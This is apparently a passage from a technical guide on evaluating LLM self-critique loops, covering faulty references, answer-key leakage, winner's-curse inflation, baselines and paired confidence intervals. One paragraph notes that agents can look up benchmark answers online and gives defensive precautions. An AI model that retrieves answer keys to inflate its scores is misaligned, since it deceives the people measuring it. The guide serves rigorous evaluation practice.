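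When a reference is wrong, a judge that follows it repeats its errors, while a judge that overrules it may well give the right mark. But that mark then depends on the judge's own assessment, including any blind spots it shares with the critic. It is sensible to have the judge flag references it assesses as wrong while still grading against them, and to have a person check the flagged cases.

### What scoring errors do to a comparison

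A scorer, whether a matcher, a test suite or a model with a reference, has its own rates of accepting right and wrong outputs, so the approval formula, A = f + JC, applies to it too. If those rates are the same for two configurations, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by the scorer's J.

Half the answers in *VerifyBench* are right, so a scorer's J there is twice its accuracy minus one. That gives 0.34 for the rule-based matcher and 0.92 for the best model judge. If one loop is really 5 points better than another, both scorers would rank the two loops correctly, but the matcher would show a gain of 1.7 points and the model judge a gain of 4.6.

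*From Small to Large* (2026) looks like a case of evenly spread errors. An auditing model flagged 125 medical exam questions as having doubtful answer keys. Removing these questions raised all 12 models' scores by 2 to 3 points and left their order unchanged, except that two tied models separated.

Scoring errors are more dangerous when they affect one loop more than another. Suppose loop 1 gets 70% of its tasks right and gives short answers, while loop 2 gets 75% right but puts its answers inside long explanations. The scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers from both loops. It accepts 95% of loop 1's right answers but only 85% of loop 2's, because it sometimes fails to find them. Loop 1 then scores 68% and loop 2 scores 65%, so the less accurate loop ranks higher.

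| | Truly right | Right answers accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 70% | 95% | 68.0% |
| Loop 2, if the scorer treats it the same way | 75% | 95% | 72.5% |
| Loop 2, with its longer answers | 75% | 85% | 65.0% |

The better loop now looks 3 points worse. Even a 6-point drop in acceptance, from 95% to 89%, would hide its entire advantage. This risk is realistic for self-critique loops because a critic that asks for more explanation changes the answer's form as well as its content.

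Errors in real benchmarks appear to affect some models more than others. Zhai and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam by 7.1 points before the corrections and by 4.9 after them. If the faults had affected both models equally, correcting them should have widened the lead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the order of the models stayed the same and the corrections also changed some of the questions. An audit cited in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that correcting the reference queries in a text-to-SQL benchmark did change the ranking of methods.

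Faulty references can also make a good critic look bad, and the effect grows as generators improve. Suppose 95% of a generator's answers are right, 6.5% of the keys are wrong (*Jais 3* cites 6.49% for faulty MMLU questions), and no answer happens to match a wrong key. The measured score is then about 89%, and about 55% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A perfect critic would approve those and so appear to have a false-approval rate of 55%. Before concluding that a critic is lenient on an easy benchmark, a developer should read some of the "wrong" answers it approved.

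### Work with more than one good answer

Many people who write or commission open-ended work would object to using a reference at all. An excellent essay may have almost nothing in common with the model essay, and scoring by resemblance rewards safe imitation. Any reference written beforehand may lack what readers value, such as an unexpected argument or a clear voice. The summary experiment supports this objection, and so do the coding tests that accept only one function name, so it applies even to work that seems to have a definite answer.

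The simplest way to avoid marking valid answers wrong is to collect several references. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues, did this by adding valid alternatives to its answer key. The researchers first reviewed the answers marked wrong for a few models, then realised this was unfair to the other models, whose valid alternatives would still count as wrong. Reviewing all 18,866 distinct wrong answers was impractical, so they checked every remaining answer that occurred at least six times. They accepted only three of these 532 answers, then rescored every model with the longer key. A word puzzle has few good answers, so the list soon becomes nearly complete, but even ten reference essays would leave out most good answers to an essay question.

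Itemised rubrics avoid the problem by specifying what an answer must do but not how to word it. They work well for content that experts agree is necessary, such as the legal issues a memo must address. But a rubric can't easily capture whether the whole piece is persuasive or well organised, and an output can meet every item and still be tedious to read. If a model applies the rubric, each item still depends on a model's judgement, though usually an easier one than whether the whole answer is good.

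Blind paired ratings don't require a definition of quality. A rater sees two outputs for the same task in random order and chooses the better one, so an original essay can win without matching a reference answer. This method comes closest to meeting the objection, but it measures only which configuration raters prefer, so one loop will win even if both produce poor work. Raters may also prefer a fluent answer that contains an error they didn't notice, so factual claims need a separate check.

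I don't think the objection justifies returning to the critic's approval, because the critic has the same difficulty recognising unusual good work and usually has less information. For open-ended tasks, the best affordable combination is probably a rubric to check the necessary content and blind paired ratings of a smaller sample to judge everything else.

### Checking a reference before using it

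A usable reference is independent of the critic. The developer should know who wrote it and who applies it, and neither should be the critic or a closely related model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories in the code-quality benchmark, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that results on most of the benchmark therefore measure agreement with a model.

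The developer should also finalize the reference before the run, including the matching rules and the definition of a pass, because decisions about borderline answers are easily biased once it is clear which configuration they would help. Errors found later still have to be corrected for every configuration, and all the outputs rescored. The next section covers how to keep the reference out of the loop.

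Finally, someone should check a random sample by hand, including outputs that the reference marked right. Fifty tasks would be enough to show that a benchmark like BIRD is unreliable, since about 17 of them would be faulty. Even if all fifty are sound, the true fault rate could still be as high as 6%, so a clean sample does not justify trusting a difference of one or two percentage points between configurations.

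## How is a reference set kept out of the loop it measures?

Even a sound reference gives a misleading score if information from it reaches the loop or the loop's designers. In an unusually obvious leak, a developer might test a loop on 200 questions with a correct answer key and let it stop as soon as its answer matches the key. The score would then show little about how the loop would do on a question whose answer nobody has.

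| How the reference gets in | What happens to the score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The key decides when the loop stops | Revision can never spoil a right answer, and wrong answers get extra tries | Keep the key away from the running loop |
| Someone picks the best round afterwards | The score reflects a choice that a working system could not make | Fix the rule for choosing the output in advance |
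| The developer tunes the critic's prompt on the test tasks | The prompt fits the quirks of those tasks | Tune on separate tasks |
| The developer tries many configurations and reports the winner's score | Luck counts as quality | Score the winner again on new tasks |
| The models saw the answers in training, or can look them up | The score partly measures recall | Use recent or private tasks and cut off access to the key |

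### When the answer key decides when to stop

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from having a model correct its own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. Two of the methods, *Reflexion* and RCI, had compared each answer with the key and revised only the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues repeated that procedure with up to two rounds of revision, then removed the key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full question sets and GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

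| Model and benchmark | First answer | After revision, key decides when to stop | After two rounds, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

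Without the answer key, every gain turned into a loss. When the key is used to decide which answers to revise, the loop has a perfect critic, with t = 1 and f = 0. The generator never revises a right answer, so the damage rate never applies and accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing would raise the score. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. A model that guessed among the untried options would correct half of those within two tries and reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

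It is less certain that accuracy falls than that the gains disappear. RCI's feedback prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer", which suggests that the answer has some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. But Llama-2's accuracy fell by between 20.5 and 31.5 points after two rounds under each of three prompts.

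Later work has mostly found no gains either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares giving five models a second look at their own answers with having them answer again from scratch. On MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, the second look made no detectable difference for four models and hurt the fifth. In a smaller test without the from-scratch control, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. The paper's text overlooks one exception in its own table, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% on a temporal-reasoning task after a second look and 53.0% after answering from scratch, a statistically significant gain.

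Tao and colleagues also measured the effect of a minimal leak by telling each model only whether its first answer was right. GPT-4o then scored 86.5%, up from 79.1% with unaided reflection. It corrected 33.4% of its wrong answers, about the rate expected from picking at random among the other three options, and two weaker models corrected only 17%. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, since the models kept at least 97% of them.

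*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that self-correction works differently across tasks, and Zhang's results, described earlier, included a 25-point gain for a model that started with very few right answers. The claim that models "cannot" self-correct is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the objection to letting the answer key stop the loop doesn't depend on that claim.

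### Choosing the best round afterwards

A developer can keep the key out of the loop but still use it to choose the output. In the box-drawing experiment, for instance, the final box for each image was the best of three according to the key. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found a similar fault in Agent Laboratory, a system that automates research. Over 200 trials, the system tended to choose the run with the best test score rather than runs that had done better in training and validation.

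For each model and task, Zhang reports the accuracy of the revision policy that the procedure selected, even where another policy scored higher. The same rule applies to the round limit. If accuracy on the test tasks peaks at round two and a developer then reports "our two-round loop," the developer has used the reference answers to choose the limit.

### What picking a winner costs

Suppose a developer tries ten configurations on 200 tasks each, and all ten would get 65% right in the long run. Each measured score has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 3.4 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore about 5 points too high on average, so the developer reports about 70% for a configuration that is no better than the others.

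The same calculation gives the average inflation, in points, for other numbers of configurations and tasks:

| Equally good configurations tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

These figures assume independent errors. Configurations that run on the same tasks tend to fail on the same hard ones, which shrinks the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 5.2 points to 3.7.

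When the configurations really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much. If s is the spread of true accuracy among the configurations and e is the chance error of each score, the real share of the winner's lead over the average configuration is s²/(s² + e²). With s and e both at 3.4 points, the best of ten would lead the average by about 7.3 points, and half of that would be luck. Picking the winner is still sensible, but the developer shouldn't report the score used to pick it.

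Hu and Tang measured how far selection scores exceeded true accuracy in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. The loops reused that set for up to 20 generations, and a separate set of 600 questions gave the true accuracy. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

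Automatic prompt optimisers have the same problem. GEPA, a widely used one, revises a prompt and keeps the version with the best validation score. In a test on classifying bank customers' questions, with 16 validation questions, the validation score rose by 18.8 points while true accuracy rose by 1.2. A developer who tunes a critic's prompt by hand, rereading the same 30 failures after each edit, is doing the same kind of search more slowly.

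Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Confirming each winner on the other half of the selection set before accepting it did not improve the final results. The study covers only instructions, and its largest model has 27 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for agents on long tasks.

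*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method, SIREN, which freezes the shortlist when tuning ends and evaluates it on a separate pool of tasks. SIREN repeatedly splits that pool, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. In the main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The final figure is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which may be well below the score of the configuration the developer deploys. Developers usually want the score of that one configuration, and they can measure it more directly by freezing it and scoring it on new tasks.

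### What repeated use does to a held-out set

The ten configurations in the example were a fixed list. In practice, a developer checks a score, changes something and checks again, so each new configuration depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can overfit a held-out set much faster than trying a fixed list.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses pure noise to show the danger of reusing held-out data. The paper's experiment generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such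 data, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out half to select attributes, although each check involved only one attribute and looked harmless.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each query, the program compares the scores on the training and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the noise experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted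 queries it can handle grows only quadratically.

Thresholdout's guarantee needs far more data than a typical reference set contains. Under the theorem's conditions, answering ten queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of one takes about four million held-out tasks. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant to be used directly. For a set of a few hundred tasks, Thresholdout is at best a rule of thumb.

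Another result in the paper is easier to apply. A held-out set misleads only to the extent that its answers influence later choices, and short answers limit that influence. Suppose a developer has 2,000 test tasks and learns only whether each new configuration passed a fixed threshold. For a configuration chosen without any such feedback, the chance that its measured accuracy is 5 or more points too high is at most 0.005%. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 different histories, so the bound for the sixth configuration is 32 times larger, or 0.15%. Five exact scores could form about 3 × 10¹⁶ histories, which makes the bound useless. With 200 tasks, the bound is useless even for yes-or-no answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a leaderboard method by Blum and Hardt whose guarantee uses the same idea.

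These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary tuning will usually do less damage, but a developer cannot measure the damage with the reused set. Dwork and colleagues note that collecting a fresh held-out set was previously the only known safe approach. For small reference sets, it is still the practical one.

### Answers the models already know

A model's training data may include a public benchmark, and then keeping the reference set out of the loop won't keep the answers out. This can bias a comparison in either direction. Memorised answers make first drafts more accurate and leave less for the loop to repair, which could hide a real benefit. But a critic that remembers the answers will look better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than it would on new work.

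Tao and colleagues used datasets released after the training cut-off dates of their five main models. This precaution stops working as newer models come out. MalAlgoQA dates from 2024, and GPT-5.2, which they added in an appendix, could well have been trained on it.

Agents pose a more direct risk because they can look up the answers. The human fixes for SWE-bench tasks, for example, are on the web. The developer should store the answer key on a machine that the agent cannot reach, block network access where the task allows it, and search the transcripts for the benchmark's name. Privately written tasks avoid the problem until someone publishes them or sends them to a provider that trains on its users' data.

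### Splitting the tasks and freezing the configuration

A workable design divides the tasks at random into three sets before the first run. The developer uses the development set to write the critic's prompt, read failures, set the round limit and choose among configurations. The developer uses reference labels from the calibration set to estimate the critic's error rates or set a stopping threshold, which later sections cover, and leaves the test set untouched until the end. Related tasks, such as several questions about one document, should go into the same set, because a prompt tuned on one will probably help with the others.

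Examples shown to a model also need to come from a separate set. Hu and Tang first drew the failures shown to the model from the selection set, so a larger set improved both the measurement and the information the model received. In the main study, they took failures from a separate pool of 256 questions. A hidden check that accepts or rejects revisions, like the one in the Atari experiment, also becomes part of the loop, so the final score has to come from other games.

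Before opening the test set, the developer should write down the exact model versions, prompts, sampling settings, round limit and stopping rule. The plan should also name the baselines and the main comparison, and say how crashes and unreadable answers will be handled. Hu and Tang fixed their design and hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run, archived the analysis script when 16 of 336 runs had finished, and listed every later deviation. In their exploratory runs, loops with small selection sets had lowered accuracy on the banking task, but this loss did not reappear in the planned runs.

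The developer then runs the final test once. If a bug makes the results unusable, the developer can fix it, rerun every configuration and report the rerun. But if a disappointing score leads to a new prompt, the test set has become development data, and the new prompt has to be tested on new tasks. Writing two or three test sets at the start and sealing the spares is easier than finding comparable tasks a year later.

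### Baselines at the same cost

A loop that beats a single draft may do so only because it uses more computation. Three baselines separate the possible causes.

The simplest baseline is a single draft, but its prompt must contain the full task description. *Self-Refine* included a task of writing a passage with 20 to 30 given words, and the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback step did. In that paper, self-correction raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a single draft covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

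The next baseline is the loop without its critic. The generator gets its draft back the same number of times, with a fixed instruction to improve it but no critique or verdict. Any advantage of the full loop over this baseline comes from the critic. In Tao and colleagues' control, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, which also removes the effect of the draft.

The most demanding baseline is voting, also called self-consistency, in which the generator writes several independent drafts and a program returns the most common answer. In Huang and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

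*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) matched token use more exactly. The study ran seven methods, including Self-Refine and *Reflexion*, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. For each question, the model also wrote 16 independent solutions. Mirzaei drew subsets of these to calculate the accuracy of voting with up to 16 drafts, then compared each method with voting at the same number of generated tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and in 10 the method was reliably worse. On the harder benchmark, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with voting.

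In five of the six settings in the results table, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single draft, although it used about five times as many tokens. The revisions probably changed very few final answers. On the smallest model, *Reflexion*'s self-check approved all 150 answers on both benchmarks and the loop never revised anything, but accuracy was 74% on one benchmark and 46% on the other.

Counting only generated tokens favours loops, because they reread earlier drafts and critiques on every call. Mirzaei counted both the tokens read and the tokens written for one method, which writes eight drafts and then has the model pick the best. The method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each one it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting both made the method look worse wherever it was already clearly behind.

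Voting does not always beat refinement. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. It reports matching or beating the accuracy of a 20-draft vote on most benchmarks, with between a twelfth and half of the tokens. On one competition-maths set, it beat the vote by 11.7 points with almost the same number of tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) finds that extra rounds of self-refinement help mainly models of middling ability, and that the gains are small for the tokens used. These mixed results are a reason to run the voting baseline for each new loop.

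Essays and plans have no matching answers to count, so a fair substitute is to have the critic choose the best of several independent drafts, produced using as much compute as the loop, and then have blind raters compare its choice with the loop's output. *The Little Scientist* (2026) made a similar comparison on a genomics benchmark. The best result from its agents scored 0.877, and the best of a pool of single-attempt drafts scored 0.876. Luck inflates both scores because each is a maximum taken on the benchmark itself.

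### Counting every task

The reference score should cover every task in the test set, including those where the critic never approved anything. Suppose one loop gets approval on 50 of 100 tasks. Of the approved outputs, 45 are right, and so are 20 of the other 50. A second loop gets approval on 95 tasks. Of those outputs, 70 are right, and so are 2 of the other 5. The first loop is more accurate on approved outputs, at 90% against 74%, but the second gets more tasks right overall, 72 against 65.

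Scoring every task, approved or not, matches what most loops do, because a loop that reaches its round limit returns its latest draft anyway. Some systems withhold unapproved outputs or send them to a person. For those systems, accuracy among approved outputs is useful only when reported with the share of tasks that received an answer. Crashes, timeouts and empty replies count as wrong for every configuration, unless the written plan gives a different rule.

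### Saving every draft and scoring it later

The easiest way to enforce most of these rules is to separate running the loop from scoring it. The program that runs the loop has no access to the key. It saves the full text of every draft, critique and verdict, together with the task, the round number, the tokens used and the reason for stopping. Once all the runs have finished, a second program scores every saved draft against the reference.

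A single run then gives the approval and correctness curves, the four-cell table for each round, and counts of the wrong drafts that revision repaired and the right ones it damaged. On the development tasks, it helps to let the loop continue after the critic approves a draft, because an ordinary log ends at the first approval and cannot show what a stricter stopping rule would have done. Wu and colleagues collected their labelled examples from runs in which every round triggered a revision, and needed at most 300 before-and-after pairs to estimate the repair and damage rates.

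With such a log, the developer can replay different round limits without new model calls. For a limit of three, the replay takes the first approved draft among the first three, or the third draft if the critic approved none. The replay is accurate only if the real loop would have written the same drafts up to that point, which holds when the prompts don't mention the round limit. As a check, Hu and Tang compared every result they reconstructed from GEPA's saved records with the program's own logs.

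Saving the text of answers also makes scoring mistakes easy to fix. Mirzaei regraded every answer from the stored text and corrected a scoring error in one method's results. The grader was tested on 1,819 artificial answers known to be right, each written in six formats.

The main result from the final test set should be the score at the round limit in the written plan, even though the curves again make it tempting to report the best round. The full curve should appear beside that score so that readers can see whether another limit would have done better.

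## How are two configurations compared with a confidence interval?

Suppose a developer runs two frozen configurations, A and B, on the same 400 test tasks, and an answer key marks 242 of A's outputs and 260 of B's as correct. (Here A is a label, not the approval rate.) B leads 65.0% to 60.5%. B's loop may be better, the test set may happen to contain tasks that suit it, or its generator may have happened to produce better outputs than usual in this run. A confidence interval around the 4.5-point lead shows how much of it chance could explain.

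### Tasks like these

The developer usually wants to know the difference in reference score over all tasks of the kind the loop will handle in use, not just these 400. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this explicit by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

*New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency NIST's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of questions. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the questions are also a sample, and another sample could have been easier or harder. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but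 not in generalized accuracy.

The intervals below are for generalized accuracy. They account for random variation in which test items were sampled, but not for a test set that is unrepresentative of the users' work or an answer key that favours one loop's style of answer. If the scores come from a critic that the developer has corrected with a few calibration labels, those labels add further uncertainty.

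### An interval for one configuration

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. For right-or-wrong scores this becomes √(C(1 − C)/n), where C is the reference score. For B it is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 2.4 points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 60.3% to 69.7%.

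This simple interval behaves badly near 0% and 100%. A loop that gets 20 out of 20 tasks right has a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 tasks had proved the loop infallible. With 19 out of 20, the interval extends to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

(C + z²/2n ± z√(C(1 − C)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It pulls the centre slightly towards 50% and never leaves the range from 0% to 100%. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For B it runs from 60.2% to 69.5%, and for A from 55.6% to 65.2%. At 400 tasks the two methods hardly differ, but there is no reason to prefer the simple one, since standard statistical software includes both.

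### An interval for the difference

The two scores leave out the most useful information, which is how the configurations did on each task:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 231 | 11 | 242 |
| A wrong | 29 | 129 | 158 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

On each task, the paired difference is B's score minus A's. It is +1 on the 29 tasks that only B got right, −1 on the 11 that only A got right, and 0 on the other 360. The average is D = (29 − 11)/400, or 4.5 points. Its standard error is

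√((b + a)/n − D²) / √n

where b and a are the counts 29 and 11. That gives 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.6. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for B's lead, but the lead could be anywhere from small to substantial.

Suppose the developer had only the two scores, 65.0% and 60.5%, and treated them as coming from separate sets of 400 tasks. The standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 3.4 points. The interval would run from about −2.2 to 11.2 points, so the developer could not rule out noise as the cause of the same 4.5-point lead.

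The intervals differ because most of the uncertainty in each score comes from how many hard tasks the test set contains. A set with many hard tasks lowers both scores together and leaves the difference almost unchanged. The paired calculation cancels this shared variation, while the unpaired one counts it twice. In this example the two configurations' scores have a correlation of 0.79, so pairing removes 79% of the variance of the difference. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between different frontier models. Scores from two loops that share a generator will often be more strongly correlated than that, so pairing is especially useful for comparing loops.

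The unpaired formula is still right when the configurations ran on different tasks, or when someone else has published only the totals.

McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same comparison. It uses only the 40 tasks on which the configurations disagree, because the 360 on which they agree carry no evidence about which is better. If the configurations were equally good, each of the 40 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 29 to 11, in either direction, which is about 0.006.

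The test has several approximate versions, which seldom disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons on 500 tasks and found that every version had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%. The exact version was slightly more cautious and detected about 3% fewer of the real differences. The choice can matter when the p-value is near the threshold. Two open models differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, and the p-value was 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one. Choosing the test in advance prevents a developer from picking the more convenient result.

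### The bootstrap over tasks

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population of tasks and draws new test sets from it:

1. For each task, record both configurations' scores side by side.
2. Draw n tasks at random from the n in the test set, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the average difference, B minus A, over the drawn tasks.
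4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences. The values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Each draw must use the same tasks for both configurations, because drawing tasks separately for each would lose the pairing. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses the same drawn examples for every method it compares and averages over training seeds within each draw.

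For a plain difference in accuracy, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary in that case. It is more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as tokens used per correct output. For that quantity, the developer divides each configuration's total tokens by its total correct outputs in step 3 and compares the two ratios.

### When tasks come in groups

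Both methods assume that the tasks are independent draws, but often they are not. For example, a test set may have five questions about each of 80 documents. If a loop misreads a document, it may get all five questions wrong, so those five results carry less information than results from five questions about different documents.

A common approximation multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same group. In the worked example with 80 groups of five, ρ = 0.1 would widen the interval slightly, to between 0.9 and 8.1 points. With ρ = 0.5 it would run from −0.8 to 9.8, and the evidence for B would no longer be convincing. The relevant ρ is the correlation between the paired differences, because two loops may both score poorly on the same documents without either looking better than the other.

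Miller's formula for the standard error needs no separate estimate of ρ. Each group's total is the sum, over its tasks, of the task's difference minus the overall average difference. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared group totals, divided by n. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the equivalent calculation for a single model's score gave a standard error three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one. The equivalent change to the bootstrap is to draw whole groups in step 2.

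These corrections need a good number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. With 10 templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time, and a bootstrap over templates contained it 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to at least 93%.

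Data from a single group give no information about variation between groups. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from one code repository, the bootstrap interval over repositories never contained the true score.

The right grouping depends on how the test set was built. Kotawala grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, by their 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models on the leaderboard differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. With the subjects treated as groups, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark has, because the gap came mainly from certain subjects. That correction is right for predicting performance on new subjects, but too severe if the developer cares about exactly these 14 subjects in these proportions. Qiu found a similar contrast on competition maths problems, where ordinary intervals covered the true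 score 58% of the time when the mix of topics and difficulty changed between draws, and 99% when the mix stayed fixed.

### Running the same loop twice

A loop can also give different results when rerun on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve combinations of model, settings and surrounding software, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between two single runs of that agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point improvement measured with one run each could easily be due to chance.

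Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most likely next token. The runs still diverged, because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Exact repetition is possible in simpler conditions. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, ran small models on one laptop, and every repeated output was identical byte for byte. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between tasks.

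The paired interval from single runs already includes this run-to-run variation, because each task's result contains whatever luck occurred on it. Repeated runs make the interval narrower. The developer averages each configuration's scores on a task over K runs, takes the difference, and treats it as one observation. The standard error is then

√((ω² + σ²/K) / n)

where ω² is the variance between tasks in the true difference, and σ² is the run-to-run variance of the two configurations added together. Extra runs shrink only σ², while extra tasks shrink both terms. If ω² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.06, which together are close to the total in the worked example, the results are:

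| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per configuration | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 1.3 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 |

For a given total number of runs, using new tasks lowers the standard error more than repeating runs on the same tasks whenever ω² is above zero. Repeated runs make sense when tasks are scarce or their references are expensive, as with expert-written rubrics. No number of runs on the 400 tasks could bring the standard error below 1.0. Counting 400 tasks with five runs each as 2,000 independent results is a common mistake that makes the interval too narrow.

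How much repeated runs help depends on the relative size of the two variances. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually made up most of the variation in a paired difference. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models near 50% accuracy can detect gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

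Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These numbers account only for run-to-run variation, so they apply to claims that one agent is better on the same 500 tasks. They understate the evidence needed for a claim about new tasks.

If two configurations differ only in their critic, the developer can save computation by starting both loops from the same saved set of first drafts. A lucky first draft then helps both equally. The developer can also repeat the entire comparison to see whether the gap persists. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) does this for systems that answer questions about videos, testing whether the paired difference changes from one execution to the next.

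### How many tasks to collect

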